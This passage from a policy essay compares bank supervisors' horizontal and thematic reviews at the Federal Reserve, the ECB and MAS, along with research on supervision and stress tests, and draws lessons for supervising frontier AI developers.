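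The complaint about unwritten rules is more troubling. The manual formally forbade them. If examiners thought a bank needed to change something, they had to issue a supervisory finding. They could offer lesser suggestions only orally at the final meeting, not on the agenda or slides, and they had to say that nobody would follow up. In the manual's example, an examiner mentions that many banks of similar size require a discussion of what went well or badly each time they use their emergency funding plans.

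The bank was free to ignore the suggestion, but a cautious manager would probably comply, because it came from people who had just examined the bank and whose programme would also rate it at the end of the year. The rule that kept the suggestion out of the letter was intended to stop advice from becoming an obligation, but it may have made the advice harder to dispute. The bank would also find it harder to learn whether its competitors had heard the same thing.

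The manual also allowed staff to use the range of practice to "calibrate assessments". This could mean giving the same grade to the same weakness at every bank, which is one of the main reasons for comparing banks, or lowering a bank's grade because another bank does better. The manual does not distinguish between the two, and the letters that might show which happened more often are confidential.

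The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, from June 2026, promises that under the new policy examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to adopt best practices, though reviews may still identify them. Aiken and Williams also promised to reverse the earlier directive against non-binding observations. If examiners put these observations in writing, a bank can see what they advised and that it may decline.

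Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who preceded Bowman as vice chair for supervision, thinks the restrictions on horizontal reviews are a mistake. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), he argues that financial risks change faster than regulations, and that comparing banks reveals patterns supervisors might otherwise miss, such as problems at one bank that worsen problems at another. He also thinks that the reviews make supervisors' judgements fairer and more consistent, and that they were never meant to impose rigid benchmarks.

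Barr is defending a system he used to run, and examiners may not use reviews as intended. But the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because neither thinks the best bank's practice should be required of the others. The Federal Reserve could prevent that by barring examiners from judging banks against their best peer, however many reviews it ran. The case for running fewer reviews therefore has to rest on the resources they require.

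There is some evidence that horizontal reviews can delay the closing of findings. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and Soundness Findings* (2026) examined how supervisors followed up on findings at large banks outside the group of eight, including findings from 2023 and 2024. For most of the horizontal findings in the sample, supervisors took several months to confirm the fixes after the banks had submitted their evidence, mainly because they waited for the next annual horizontal review. A bank that had fixed its problem in the spring might therefore have carried an open finding for much of the year.

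That burden is real, but it comes from the review schedule rather than from comparing banks. Supervisors could compare banks once and then check each bank's fixes as soon as it finished them. The 2025 manual already had a short examination for this, with no scope memo or entry letter required. The inspector general made no recommendations because the Federal Reserve had already changed its approach.

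The new approach relies more on banks' internal auditors. If they are effective and have confirmed that a problem is fixed, examiners should generally assess their work instead of repeating it. This may well save time. Barr objects that it lets the bank decide when it has complied, and points out that the inspector general of the US housing finance regulator warned about a similar arrangement in 2018. Another drawback for horizontal reviews is that auditors at different banks may disagree about what counts as fixed.

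Bowman and Barr disagree about which weaknesses matter. In *Supervision and regulation*, Bowman defends the narrower focus by citing a review of all outstanding findings, which showed that many concerned procedures or documentation. Staff carried out that review under the new, stricter standard. It can show that many old findings were procedural, but not that the weaknesses were harmless. Barr replies that bad management usually shows up in inconsistent processes and unclear responsibilities before it shows up as a shortage of capital or cash. He cites research in which ratings of banks' management helped predict their later performance.

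Barr seems to me to have the stronger argument on this point, but the research looked at ratings of management as a whole, so it cannot show that any particular procedural finding was worth making.

 The research does suggest that examiners should not dismiss a weakness merely because it has not yet cost the bank money.

The instruction to judge banks against supervisory expectations is hardest to follow where none exist. The manual recommends a common team for new activities, but these are where supervisors are least likely to have set expectations. Without expectations, supervisors can describe the range of practice and tell the lowest bank where it stands, but to issue a finding they must show that its practice is dangerous in itself or breaks a rule. Supervisors of AI developers would face this difficulty with almost every practice they looked at. To do more than describe those practices,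 they would have to write expectations soon after their first comparisons.

### What has happened since

The Federal Reserve has not abolished horizontal reviews, but it now examines large banks mainly one at a time, with smaller coordinated reviews "in limited instances". In June 2026 it said it would decide during each year's planning which reviews were worth their cost. It does not appear to have published how many horizontal reviews its deputy director has approved since October 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how rare they have become.

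The change is clearest for the large banks outside the group of eight. There were 33 of them at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve used to put all or nearly all of them through horizontal reviews of capital, liquidity and other risks, with the same scope for every bank. Since the start of 2026 it has planned to review smaller groups of banks that are similar in size, complexity, business and risk. The scope may differ from bank to bank, and examiners will rely as far as possible on other regulators' existing work.

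Comparing fewer banks may not weaken a review much, because one very weak bank still stands out and a gap between similar banks is harder to excuse. Differences in scope and reliance on other regulators' examinations are a greater concern. If another regulator examined two of the five banks with its own questions, a gap between those two and the other three may be due more to the different questions than to differences between the banks.

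The Federal Reserve will also have fewer people to compare banks. Barr reported plans to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by 30 per cent by the end of 2026, and horizontal reviews are among that staff's main tasks. In a speech published in June (Federal Reserve, 2026), he warned that the cuts and the restrictions on horizontal reviews "may leave us unable to uncover key issues". He noted that outstanding findings at the largest banks had fallen to roughly half their 2024 level by the end of 2025.

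The restrictions on horizontal reviews can explain little of that fall, since they were only two months old at the time. Supervisors were already shifting their priorities, and banks may have fixed some of the problems. The number of findings is also a poor measure of whether the policy is working, because it falls both when banks improve and when examiners are less thorough.

In October 2026 Bowman announced a larger reorganisation. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will divide supervision into five regions that follow state lines, each under a single leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. The effect on horizontal reviews is not yet clear. A single leader could make judgements more consistent within a region, but finding differences between regions would require comparing banks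 across them. Under the 2025 manual, the teams for the eight largest banks worked from Boston, New York, Richmond and San Francisco, and the specialist groups that ran horizontal reviews were one of the main links between them.

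## What the European Central Bank's thematic reviews found and changed

The Federal Reserve's manuals show how it runs horizontal reviews, but it keeps most of the results confidential. The ECB publishes more. It has reported the results of some thematic reviews without naming the banks, and it followed the banks for several years after its largest review of climate risk. Neither the supervisors nor the banks knew much about climate risk at the start, so that review may be a better guide to frontier AI than a review of a well-established subject.

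### Expectations before comparison

Climate change can cost a bank money in two main ways. Floods, droughts and fires can damage the buildings that secure its loans, which supervisors call physical risk. New laws or technologies can ruin a borrower, such as a company that burns coal for power, and supervisors call this transition risk.

In November 2020 the ECB published a guide with 13 supervisory expectations for how banks should manage these and other environmental risks. In the first half of 2021 it asked 112 large banks to assess themselves against the guide and submit plans for meeting it, according to the Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2022*. The ECB's *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector* (2021) found that no bank was close to meeting all the expectations, and that few had adopted practices that noticeably affected their strategy or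 the risks they took.

The ECB wrote its expectations before it compared the banks, so it could say that every bank fell short. But the expectations were broad. The first asks banks to understand how climate and environmental risks affect their business environment, and a supervisor would struggle to say how much understanding is enough without seeing what several banks had done.

### How the 2022 review worked

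The next year the ECB and national authorities examined 107 large banks and 79 smaller ones, with combined assets of €25 trillion. The ECB's *Walking the talk* (2022) describes the method and results. All the large banks answered questions about their strategy, governance, general approach to risk and materiality assessment, which is a bank's judgement of which risks are big enough to matter to it. Some also answered questions about specific risks, such as losses on loans, depending on their business. The smaller banks answered fewer questions, and the figures below cover only the large banks.

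Supervisors scored each bank on three scales. Soundness measured the quality of a practice, from "red flag" through basic and emerging to leading. Comprehensiveness measured how many of the bank's important risks and portfolios the practice covered, and effectiveness measured whether the bank carried it out. The 2021 exercise had looked mainly at soundness, which can be misleading on its own. For example, a mortgage lender might have an excellent method for judging transition risk at the few companies it lends to, but no method for judging whether its mortgaged houses will flood.

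To test effectiveness, supervisors asked for the files of some of a bank's largest clients that seemed exposed. They chose these clients partly using outside data on companies' production plans for the next five years. In one anonymised example, a power company had expanded its coal capacity in 2021 and had no concrete plans to add any other kind before 2025. A supervisor who knew this could check the bank's credit file to see whether anyone at the bank had noticed.

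This is probably the part of the review most worth copying for AI. An examiner could pick several models a developer's staff already use and ask for the results of every test the developer's policy required before staff could use them.

Each bank's regular supervisors conducted its interviews, so the reviews relied more on a common scope than on a common team. Small gaps between banks' scores may therefore reflect differences between examiners, but such differences hardly affect findings that were true of nearly all the banks.

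### Practices that existed mostly on paper

More than 85 per cent of the large banks had at least basic practices in most areas. Typically they had made a first map of their exposures, decided who was responsible and chosen some indicators to watch. About 10 per cent, laggards by either definition, had made no material progress in a year.

The results on the other two scales were much worse. The ECB found blind spots at 96 per cent of the banks, and considered 60 per cent of those banks to have major gaps. It also found that 55 per cent had designed practices but had not implemented them properly. Some had declared relevant clients out of scope, while others had ignored information they already held when they made lending decisions. In a fifth of cases, banks admitted that they had not completed actions their boards had approved for the past year.

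Supervisors found that 21 banks had not reported any material exposure to these risks, and that none of them had fully examined its main types of risk and its main portfolios. If the ECB had relied on the banks' own reports, these 21 might have looked like the safest in the group. An AI developer that reports no dangerous capabilities after running a narrow set of tests could look safe for the same reason.

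### What the public and the banks learned

The published report includes a chart with a bar for each of the 107 banks, showing how many areas the bank handled at each level of soundness. Readers could see how far behind the weakest banks were, but not which banks they were, so no depositor or investor could act on the information. A bank that knew its own scores could probably work out roughly how it compared with the others.

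The ECB also sent each large bank a private letter listing the bank's shortcomings, more than 25 on average, with a deadline for fixing each. It used the date in the bank's own plan if that was reasonable, and otherwise set one after comparing all the banks' plans. A bank that wanted three years for work its peers expected to finish in one would have had to explain why.

The ECB (2022) announced minimum deadlines alongside the results. Banks had until March 2023 to complete a full materiality assessment, until the end of 2023 to include climate and environmental risks in their governance, strategy and risk management, and until the end of 2024 to meet the remaining expectations. More than 30 banks received binding requirements straight away. For a small number of banks, the year's climate work also affected their overall supervisory scores, which influence how much capital they must hold.

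To spread good practice, the ECB published *Good practices for climate-related and environmental risk management* (2022), a compendium of 26 practices from more than 25 unnamed banks. One bank, for instance, used hazard maps and details of each type of building to estimate the damage that floods, droughts and fires could do to its mortgaged properties. Some entries describe both simple and complex methods for the same task, which helps banks that could not copy the most advanced method.

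The ECB altered some of the examples or combined them with similar ones from other banks. It warned that a bank could not necessarily reproduce them and that they might not be enough to meet its expectations. Combining examples helps to protect the banks' secrets and may discourage banks from all copying a single method. But outsiders cannot check whether a practice worked at the bank where the ECB found it. The ECB chose the examples because they fitted its expectations, and many of the losses that would test them have not happened yet.

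### After the deadlines

Soundness improved a great deal. The figures below come from *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, by ECB Executive Board member Elderson (2025). Both columns use the 2022 scoring grid.

| Practices in place | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Basic | 54% | 17% |
| Emerging | 18% | 22% |
| Leading | 3% | 56% |

Elderson presents these as percentages of banks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 report. It found that more than 85 per cent of banks had at least basic practices in most areas, so the share with no practices can't have been a quarter. The figures may instead be averages across banks and areas. Either way, the improvement is too large to be explained by a difference in definition.

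Letters were not enough for some banks, so the ECB also issued binding decisions. It issued 28 after the March 2023 deadline, 22 of which threatened a penalty for every day of delay. After the deadline at the end of 2023, it issued such decisions to nine banks. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't reliably measure progress because the two deadlines covered different requirements.

In July 2025 the ECB was still assessing whether banks had met its final deadline, which required full alignment with its expectations by the end of 2024. It does not appear to have published how many banks met every expectation on time. Elderson (2026), in *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management*, reported that all banks now had the "foundational architecture" to manage these risks, which is a weaker claim than full alignment.

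The ECB has penalised at least two banks for missing deadlines to complete an adequate materiality assessment, the first thing it had asked for. In November 2025 it imposed a penalty of €187,650 on the Spanish bank ABANCA, which was 65 days late (ECB, 2025). In February 2026 it imposed one of €7,551,050 on Crédit Agricole, a much larger French bank, which was 75 days late (ECB, 2026). That is about €2,900 a day for ABANCA and €101,000 a day for Crédit Agricole, because the ECB considers a bank's turnover as well as the seriousness and length of the breach.

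Neither penalty was large for the bank that paid it, although the publicity may have been more painful. The announcements also publicly identified two laggards, at least three years after a review that had named no banks. The process took more than five years from the guide to the second penalty, which would be far too slow for AI developers.

### Better documents or lower risk

The table measures only soundness. As Elderson points out, a bank counts as having a leading practice even if it applies that practice to only some of its loans. The ECB had added comprehensiveness and effectiveness to the 2022 review because soundness alone was not informative enough, but its main published measure of progress again used only soundness. The ECB does not appear to have published scores for the other two scales at the end of 2024.

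Other evidence is mixed. All banks now include climate risk in their stress tests, up from 41 per cent in 2022. But three-quarters do not yet cover every material climate and environmental risk when they assess how much capital they need, and only a third explicitly include climate risk in their capital plans. Banks often apply a sound method to one region or type of loan but not to others, sometimes leaving out mortgages. In May 2026 Elderson still thought banks were "very likely" underestimating the risks. About two-thirds of banks did not systematically link their assessments of risks such as water scarcity to action on those risks.

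A bank can reduce its climate risk by lending less against houses on a flood plain or persuading borrowers to protect them. It can also keep the loans and hold more capital against losses. The ECB's published results contain little information on how often banks have done any of these. They do show that banks have become more aware of their climate risk, which they generally need to be before they can manage it. More than 90 per cent now consider themselves materially exposed, up from about half in 2021.

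The same gap could occur at an AI developer. A company might answer a review by writing an excellent policy on access to model weights while 700 people could still copy them. A year later, an examiner would need to read the policy and count again how many people can copy the weights.

### Whether the review caused the improvement

The ECB reviewed nearly all the large banks it supervises at about the same time, so there was no similar group of unreviewed banks to compare them with. The 79 smaller banks cannot serve as a comparison group because supervisors reviewed them too. During those years, the European Union also passed a law requiring banks to plan for the move to a low-carbon economy, and floods and heatwaves made physical risk harder to dismiss. Banks might therefore have improved without the review, though perhaps not as quickly. Statistical studies of other kinds of supervision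 have found ways to address this problem.

Even if the ECB caused the improvements, its published results cannot show which part of the process worked, because the letters, the compendium and the threat of penalties all reached the same banks within a short period. Someone who wanted to do the same for AI developers would not know whether publishing good practices would be enough or whether the banks improved mainly because of the binding decisions. The ECB needed 28 such decisions, which suggests that many banks would have been slow to act without them.

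The ECB was also assessing its own work, since it wrote the expectations, scored the banks against them and reported how much the scores had risen. Elderson called the progress a testament to the effectiveness of the ECB's strategy, and in January 2026 the ECB (2026) said that its follow-up and binding decisions had helped banks to assess climate risk better. Although there is no particular reason to doubt the scores, and Elderson himself raised the caveat that weakens them most, supervisors who have spent years on a programme have reason to see progress in it. Reusing the 2022 grid made the scores comparable over time, but it also gave banks two years to learn what earned a good score.

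Starling Insights' *Lessons on Supervisory Effectiveness* (2026) summarises a working paper from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, which argues for judging supervision by its outcomes rather than by how active it is. Letters, findings and binding decisions are activity. Higher soundness scores are closer to an outcome, but a bank could earn them without reducing the money it would lose in a flood.

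### Checking the models that banks build

The result of a second large ECB project, the Targeted Review of Internal Models, is easier to interpret. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, which give riskier loans more weight. Large banks may calculate some of these weights with their own statistical models. A bank whose model makes its loans look safer needs less capital, so it has a reason to prefer an optimistic model.

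The ECB launched its targeted review of banks' internal models in 2016 to check that the models followed the rules. It also wanted their results to differ only where the underlying risks differed, according to MFSA's *ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models* (2021), the Maltese regulator's copy of the ECB's announcement. Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on these investigations by type of model, with separate sections for loans to households and small firms, loans that rarely default, and trading risks.

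The ECB shared what it had learned before the review ended. Mondaq's *ECB SSM issues stark warning in its spring update on TRIM* describes an April 2019 progress report that drew on comparisons across banks and listed common or critical shortcomings in market risk models. A bank could use the list to check its own models for the same mistakes.

Supervisors made more than 5,000 findings, or about 25 per investigation. The ECB (2021) estimated that around a third of them had a material effect, for instance on how much capital a bank needed. It let banks keep using their models, in some cases with conditions. Corrections raised risk-weighted assets calculated with the investigated models by 12 per cent, or about €275 billion (ECB, 2021).

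An increase in risk-weighted assets makes a bank look weaker even though it has lost no money. A bank with €14 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 14 per cent. If supervisors correct its models and the risk-weighted assets rise to €105 billion, the ratio falls to about 13.3 per cent. Sharecast's *Eurozone banks underreport risky assets* put the actual average fall in banks' ratios between 2018 and 2021 at a similar 0.7 percentage points. A bank near its minimum ratio would have had to raise capital or take less risk, whereas a better climate policy might not have had such consequences.

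The review resembles an examination of how AI developers evaluate their own models. A developer that tests less thoroughly may find less danger, and its safety framework will then require fewer costly safeguards. Like the ECB, a supervisor could leave the testing to the companies and check whether their methods were sound and whether similar models received similar results.

Correcting the banks' errors raised their total risk-weighted assets by 12 per cent. Random errors would have largely cancelled out, so the rise suggests that the errors tended to favour the banks. However, supervisors who look for underestimates will find more of them, and may add a safety margin when they are unsure, which would also raise the total. Like banks, AI developers have an incentive to underestimate risk, so a supervisor should expect their mistakes to lean the same way.

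However, the 12 per cent rise does not show whether the ECB achieved its other aim of reducing unjustified differences between banks. If every bank's figure had risen by 12 per cent, those differences would have been proportionally as large as before. To test whether they shrank, the ECB would need to compare the results of different banks' models for the same or similar borrowers, before and after the corrections.

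AI evaluations would also be harder to check. A bank that predicts that 2 per cent of its mortgages will default can wait a few years and count the defaults, but nobody can safely test a prediction that a model is unable to help build a weapon by waiting to see what happens. The closest parallel in banking is loans that rarely default, because a bank has few past defaults to check its model against. Supervisors can still ask whether the method is reasonable and whether other firms treat similar cases the same way, but they have to rely more on judgement.

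### Singapore's review of banks' AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has carried out a thematic review of AI itself, though at banks rather than frontier AI developers. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), MAS reviewed selected banks' practices in mid-2024 and published its observations that December. This was far quicker than either of the ECB's projects, but publishing observations takes less work than writing to every bank and enforcing deadlines.

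MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) covers how banks identify and list the AI they use, check models before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A review of AI developers would also need to cover these subjects. The list matters because a company that does not know which models its staff are using cannot show that it tested them. The good practices that MAS saw included forums that bring together different parts of a bank to oversee AI. The banks' tests included simulated attacks on a model and checks on how well it works for different groups of people. The dangers are very different from those that frontier developers worry about, so the paper is more useful as an example of how to organise a review than as a source of safety standards.

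MAS hoped that other financial institutions would follow the good practices too. It presented its paper as a set of observations, but the law firm K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the contents as recommendations, and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* listed "AI testing requirements" among them. The Federal Reserve now forbids examiners to grade banks against their best peer, but in Singapore the outside advisers and analysts that firms rely on began to turn good practice into a rule without examiners being involved.

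The ECB seems aware of the danger. When it updated its climate compendium in May 2026 with practices from more than 60 banks, Elderson stressed that a bank could comply fully with the law without adopting any of them, but a cautious bank may adopt them anyway.

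## Whether supervision and peer comparison change how firms behave

Economists have looked for the kind of comparison group that the ECB's climate review lacked in cases where supervisors watched some banks more closely than others for reasons that had little to do with the banks' behavior. Few such studies exist. Woods suspects that academics have neglected supervision because it is hard to observe, and those who do study it usually need confidential data from supervisors.

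None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of comparing firms with one another. Some measure the effects of supervision in general, and others measure the effects of stress tests, which combine comparison with close questioning, capital requirements and publicity.

### More attention from supervisors

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses differences in bank size between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 although the banking industry has moved. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the most important in one district and unremarkable in another.

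Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that a bank's size rank within its district affects how closely they watch it. Roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the banks' results from 1991 to 2014.

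The share of troubled loans was about a quarter (0.48 percentage points) lower at the top banks than at the matched banks, though this result was only weakly significant. The top banks' earnings were also steadier, with a standard deviation about 60 per cent of that at the matched banks. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The differences were largest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9 to 10 per cent, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

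The study can't rule out other explanations. A bank that dominates its region may have loyal customers and weak competitors, and so less need to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits to allow for this, but acknowledge that they could not fully measure these advantages.

The study also does not show how supervision reduced risk. Supervision may have given risk managers more influence inside the bank, or led the bank to invest in better data. Supervisors may also have carried good practices from one bank to another, which is the effect Wills expects at AI developers. The data on supervisors' hours cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also excluded the very largest banks, because no comparable bank ranked lower in another district, and the Federal Reserve coordinated its supervision most closely for these banks. The study is good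 evidence that supervision reduces risk, but it provides little evidence about horizontal reviews.

A more drastic case comes from the savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgages. In 1983 one of their regional supervisors moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department left rather than move. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020). Kandrac and Schlusche later found that, with less supervision, the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, as reported in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021).

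This is also evidence about supervision in general, but it may be more relevant to AI than Hirtle and colleagues' study of hours, in which they measured what happens when supervisors pay more attention to banks they already watch. The first examiners at an AI developer would be adding to almost no existing supervision, so their effect could be larger if they knew what to look for.

### The same test for every bank

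Stress tests like the one US supervisors ran in 2009 are the most formal kind of horizontal review. Supervisors test all the banks against the same scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, so they can directly compare how much capital each would have left.

In the US version, banks submit details of their loans and other assets, and the Federal Reserve runs them through its own model. Two banks with the same capital and assets get the same result. This removes a distortion found in ordinary reviews, where some examiners are stricter than others, but an error in the model will affect every bank that holds the affected assets.

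The European version leaves more to the banks, which project their losses with their own models. Over several months, ECB staff check the projections against the ECB's models and against those of other banks. If a projection differs too much, they flag it, and the bank must justify or change it. In the final round, a bank that still has no convincing explanation must accept the ECB's view. A supervisor could treat AI developers' evaluations in much the same way.

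Kok and colleagues used the 2016 European test to find out whether this process made banks safer. They compared 63 banks that took the test with 69 that did not, in 2015 and 2017. Their main measure was the average risk weight on a bank's credit exposures. If a bank's €100 billion of exposures count as €44 billion of risk-weighted assets, its average risk weight is 44 per cent. The tested banks started at an average of 43.7 per cent, according to a World Bank blog post by two of Kok's co-authors, Müller and Ongena. After the test, their average risk weight fell by 4.2 percentage points relative to that of the untested banks, about a tenth of the starting level.

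The tested banks were much larger than the others, with average assets of €287 billion against €8.8 billion. The ECB also supervised the tested banks directly, while national authorities supervised most of the others, so the result may partly reflect other ECB actions. To reduce the size difference, Kok and colleagues dropped the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones. The result mostly persisted, but it was no longer statistically significant when only the 15 smallest tested banks remained.

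It is unlikely that banks just adjusted their models to look safer, because the result was almost the same for exposures whose risk weights come from standard rules instead of the banks' models. Two measures of how close a bank was to default also improved. However, the study found no clear effect on bad loans or on how much the banks borrowed relative to their capital.

Comparing the tested banks with one another avoids some of these difficulties, because the ECB supervised all of them. Banks that received more flags, or discussed them with the ECB for longer, reduced their risk more, although they had not been riskier beforehand. Müller and Ongena estimate that a 10 per cent increase in the intensity of scrutiny reduced risk by about 0.27 percentage points. Neither higher capital requirements nor publication of a bank's results had a similar effect. Publication may restore confidence in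 banks, as in 2009, without making them more careful.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a horizontal review, but it counted only flags from the ECB's models, not those from comparing a bank with its peers. It is therefore evidence for persistently questioning a firm's own estimates, which might work just as well one firm at a time.

In the published version, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) added that scrutiny was effective only where a bank already had a strong culture of risk management. This is discouraging if reviews are meant to improve laggards. When an examiner asks about a weakness, managers who care about security may fix it, but those who don't may work on their answer instead. Supervisors would probably need to issue binding orders to developers run by such managers, as the ECB did with some banks over climate risk.

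### How stress tests made banks more alike

Firms that all prepare for the same test may also come to resemble one another. Bräuning and Fillat, in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*, looked for this at 19 large US banks between 2011 and 2016. They recorded how each bank divided its assets among categories and measured the distance between every pair of banks, with zero meaning identical shares in every category.

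On this measure, similarity among the tested banks' portfolios rose by more than 5 per cent, while it hardly changed among large banks outside the tests. For business loans, similarity rose by about 10 per cent when Bräuning and Fillat grouped loans by the borrower's credit rating or region, and by about 5 per cent when they grouped them by industry. It is hard to say whether 5 per cent is a lot, because the scale has no natural unit, but the direction of the change is clearer. Banks that did badly in a test tended to have unusual portfolios beforehand, and afterwards moved closer to the banks that had done well.

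Bräuning and Fillat explain this with a model in which a bank tries to keep its capital near a target, e*. Without stress tests, it chooses its assets to minimise the expected value of (e* − e)², where e is the capital it will have after gains and losses. With stress tests, it minimises

E[(e* − e)²] + c · E[(e* − ẽ)²]

where E means the expected value, ẽ is the capital that the supervisor's model will show, and c is how much the bank cares about the test. The second term steers every bank away from the assets it expects to do badly in the test. If banks have similar beliefs about the supervisor's model, they will avoid the same assets.

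In this model, firms become alike without copying one another, or even knowing what the others do. A supervisor of AI developers could therefore keep each company's methods secret from the rest and still make the companies more alike by giving them all the same evaluation. Keeping the details of the evaluation secret might not help much either, because banks in the model also avoid assets whose performance in the test is uncertain, which makes their portfolios more similar.

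Each bank also became more diversified, while the tested banks as a group became less diversified. Suppose one bank has 80 per cent of its loans in property and 20 per cent in industry, and a second bank of the same size has the reverse, so their combined loans are evenly split. If the test is harsher on industrial loans, both might move to 60 per cent property and 40 per cent industry. Each bank would then depend less on a single sector, but a property crash would do more damage to the two together. A supervisor who looked at the banks one at a time would see that each was more diversified but miss the increase in their combined exposure to property.

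Banks might have become more alike simply because they faced the same opportunities after the crisis. To check this, Bräuning and Fillat compared lending by different banks to the same borrower. Banks with poor test results cut lending more, especially the kinds of loan that did badly in the test. The cuts also affected borrowers. Investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more at a company that borrowed only from banks with poor results than at a comparable company that borrowed from none of them.

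*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity and Implications* (2025), the later version of the study, reported that the banks' contributions to systemic risk, the risk of many failing together, had increased. But Kok and colleagues cite work by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner that found no evidence that US banks altered their portfolios after supervisors published the test results.

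Stress tests probably changed what banks held, and some of the change was for the better, because a bank that lends less to borrowers who would default in a recession is safer in one. But the next crisis may not resemble the scenario tested. This is a reason to vary evaluations of AI developers from year to year and to watch whether all the companies are improving at the same narrow set of tasks.

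### Supervisors who could see the problem

The statistical studies describe average effects. Inquiries into failures better explain why supervisors did not act, but they are a biased sample, because hardly anyone investigates a bank that supervisors saved.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and concluded that the institution put too much weight on consensus and too little on speaking up, and that some supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Interviews after a disaster are imperfect evidence, since people may prefer to remember having doubts. But the account fits the Federal Reserve's timid response to its 2006 comparison of stress testing.

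Supervisors can also meet resistance from outside. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, recalls that US regulators proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. The regulators had correctly identified a risk that many banks shared: more than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after large losses on commercial property. Tarullo argues that few people want strict supervisors in good times, because most households and businesses care more about getting credit than about a crisis that may never come. Supervisors of AI developers might face similar pressure over delayed products.

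Before it failed in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years by serving start-ups and technology companies. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, against roughly 45 per cent across the industry. The bank also held about twice as large a share of its assets in government and government-backed bonds as its peers did, and many of these were long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. It had dropped its protection against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

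The bank's reported capital was still well above the minimum, because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it had not sold. It reported equity of $15 billion at the end of 2022, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

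A simple review could have shown that this bank was unusual. The Federal Reserve's 2023 inquiry compared its bond holdings with those of its peers, and bank analysts had known about its unrecognised losses. But according to Tarullo, supervisors focused on how the bank managed its liquidity and paid too little attention to how much it had. The supervisory documents that the Federal Reserve released do not suggest that supervisors understood how serious the interest-rate risk was. If anyone did compare the figures at the time, the comparison did not lead to action soon enough.

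Supervisors were also slow to act on problems they had noticed. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions but not its business, and supervisors did not respond quickly or forcefully. When the bank failed an internal liquidity test in July 2022, supervisors appear to have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was only "operational". The official reports do not make clear how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from senior officials who demanded more evidence.

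Supervisors searching for the worst bank would also have had less warning about First Republic, which failed less than two months after Silicon Valley Bank. It had more uninsured deposits and more interest-rate risk than the average bank, but much less of both than Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo thinks it might have survived if the earlier failures had not frightened depositors. Supervisors can find the weakest firm without knowing how many others will be in trouble if it fails.

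### Why supervisors stick to the list

Tarullo doubts that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, since a bank should want to employ rigorous people. He gives more weight to incentives inside the agency. Senior officials can't watch everything their examiners do, so they set priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who completes the checklist has done what the agency asked. One who neglects it to pursue an unusual worry may be criticised and overruled. The bank probably won't fail soon either way, but the examiner's superiors will notice an incomplete checklist this year.

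As a result, supervision can be excessive in some areas and inadequate in others. Examiners may demand small repairs in an area on the list while missing a large danger that isn't on it. Senior officials hear about the unnecessary demands because banks complain, but they get no complaints about a danger that everybody has missed.

Horizontal reviews need a common list of questions, which can miss what is specific to one company. A team that visits five AI developers with such a list might compare access to model weights very well but never ask about an automated research system that only one of them has built. Examiners also need time at each company for their own questions, and some assurance that their superiors will not hold it against them if those questions lead nowhere.

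Tarullo nevertheless values horizontal reviews for the broad view they give of a practice or type of asset. He thinks some limits are justified where supervisors have used the reviews to impose particular procedures, but that the Federal Reserve's requirement of special approval for each review goes further than this problem justifies. He finds that the research as a whole suggests supervision has made banks safer. But he doubts, because of the bank failures of 2023, that it does so reliably enough when a bank is in danger despite complying with the rules.

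### Nuclear plants and their neighbours

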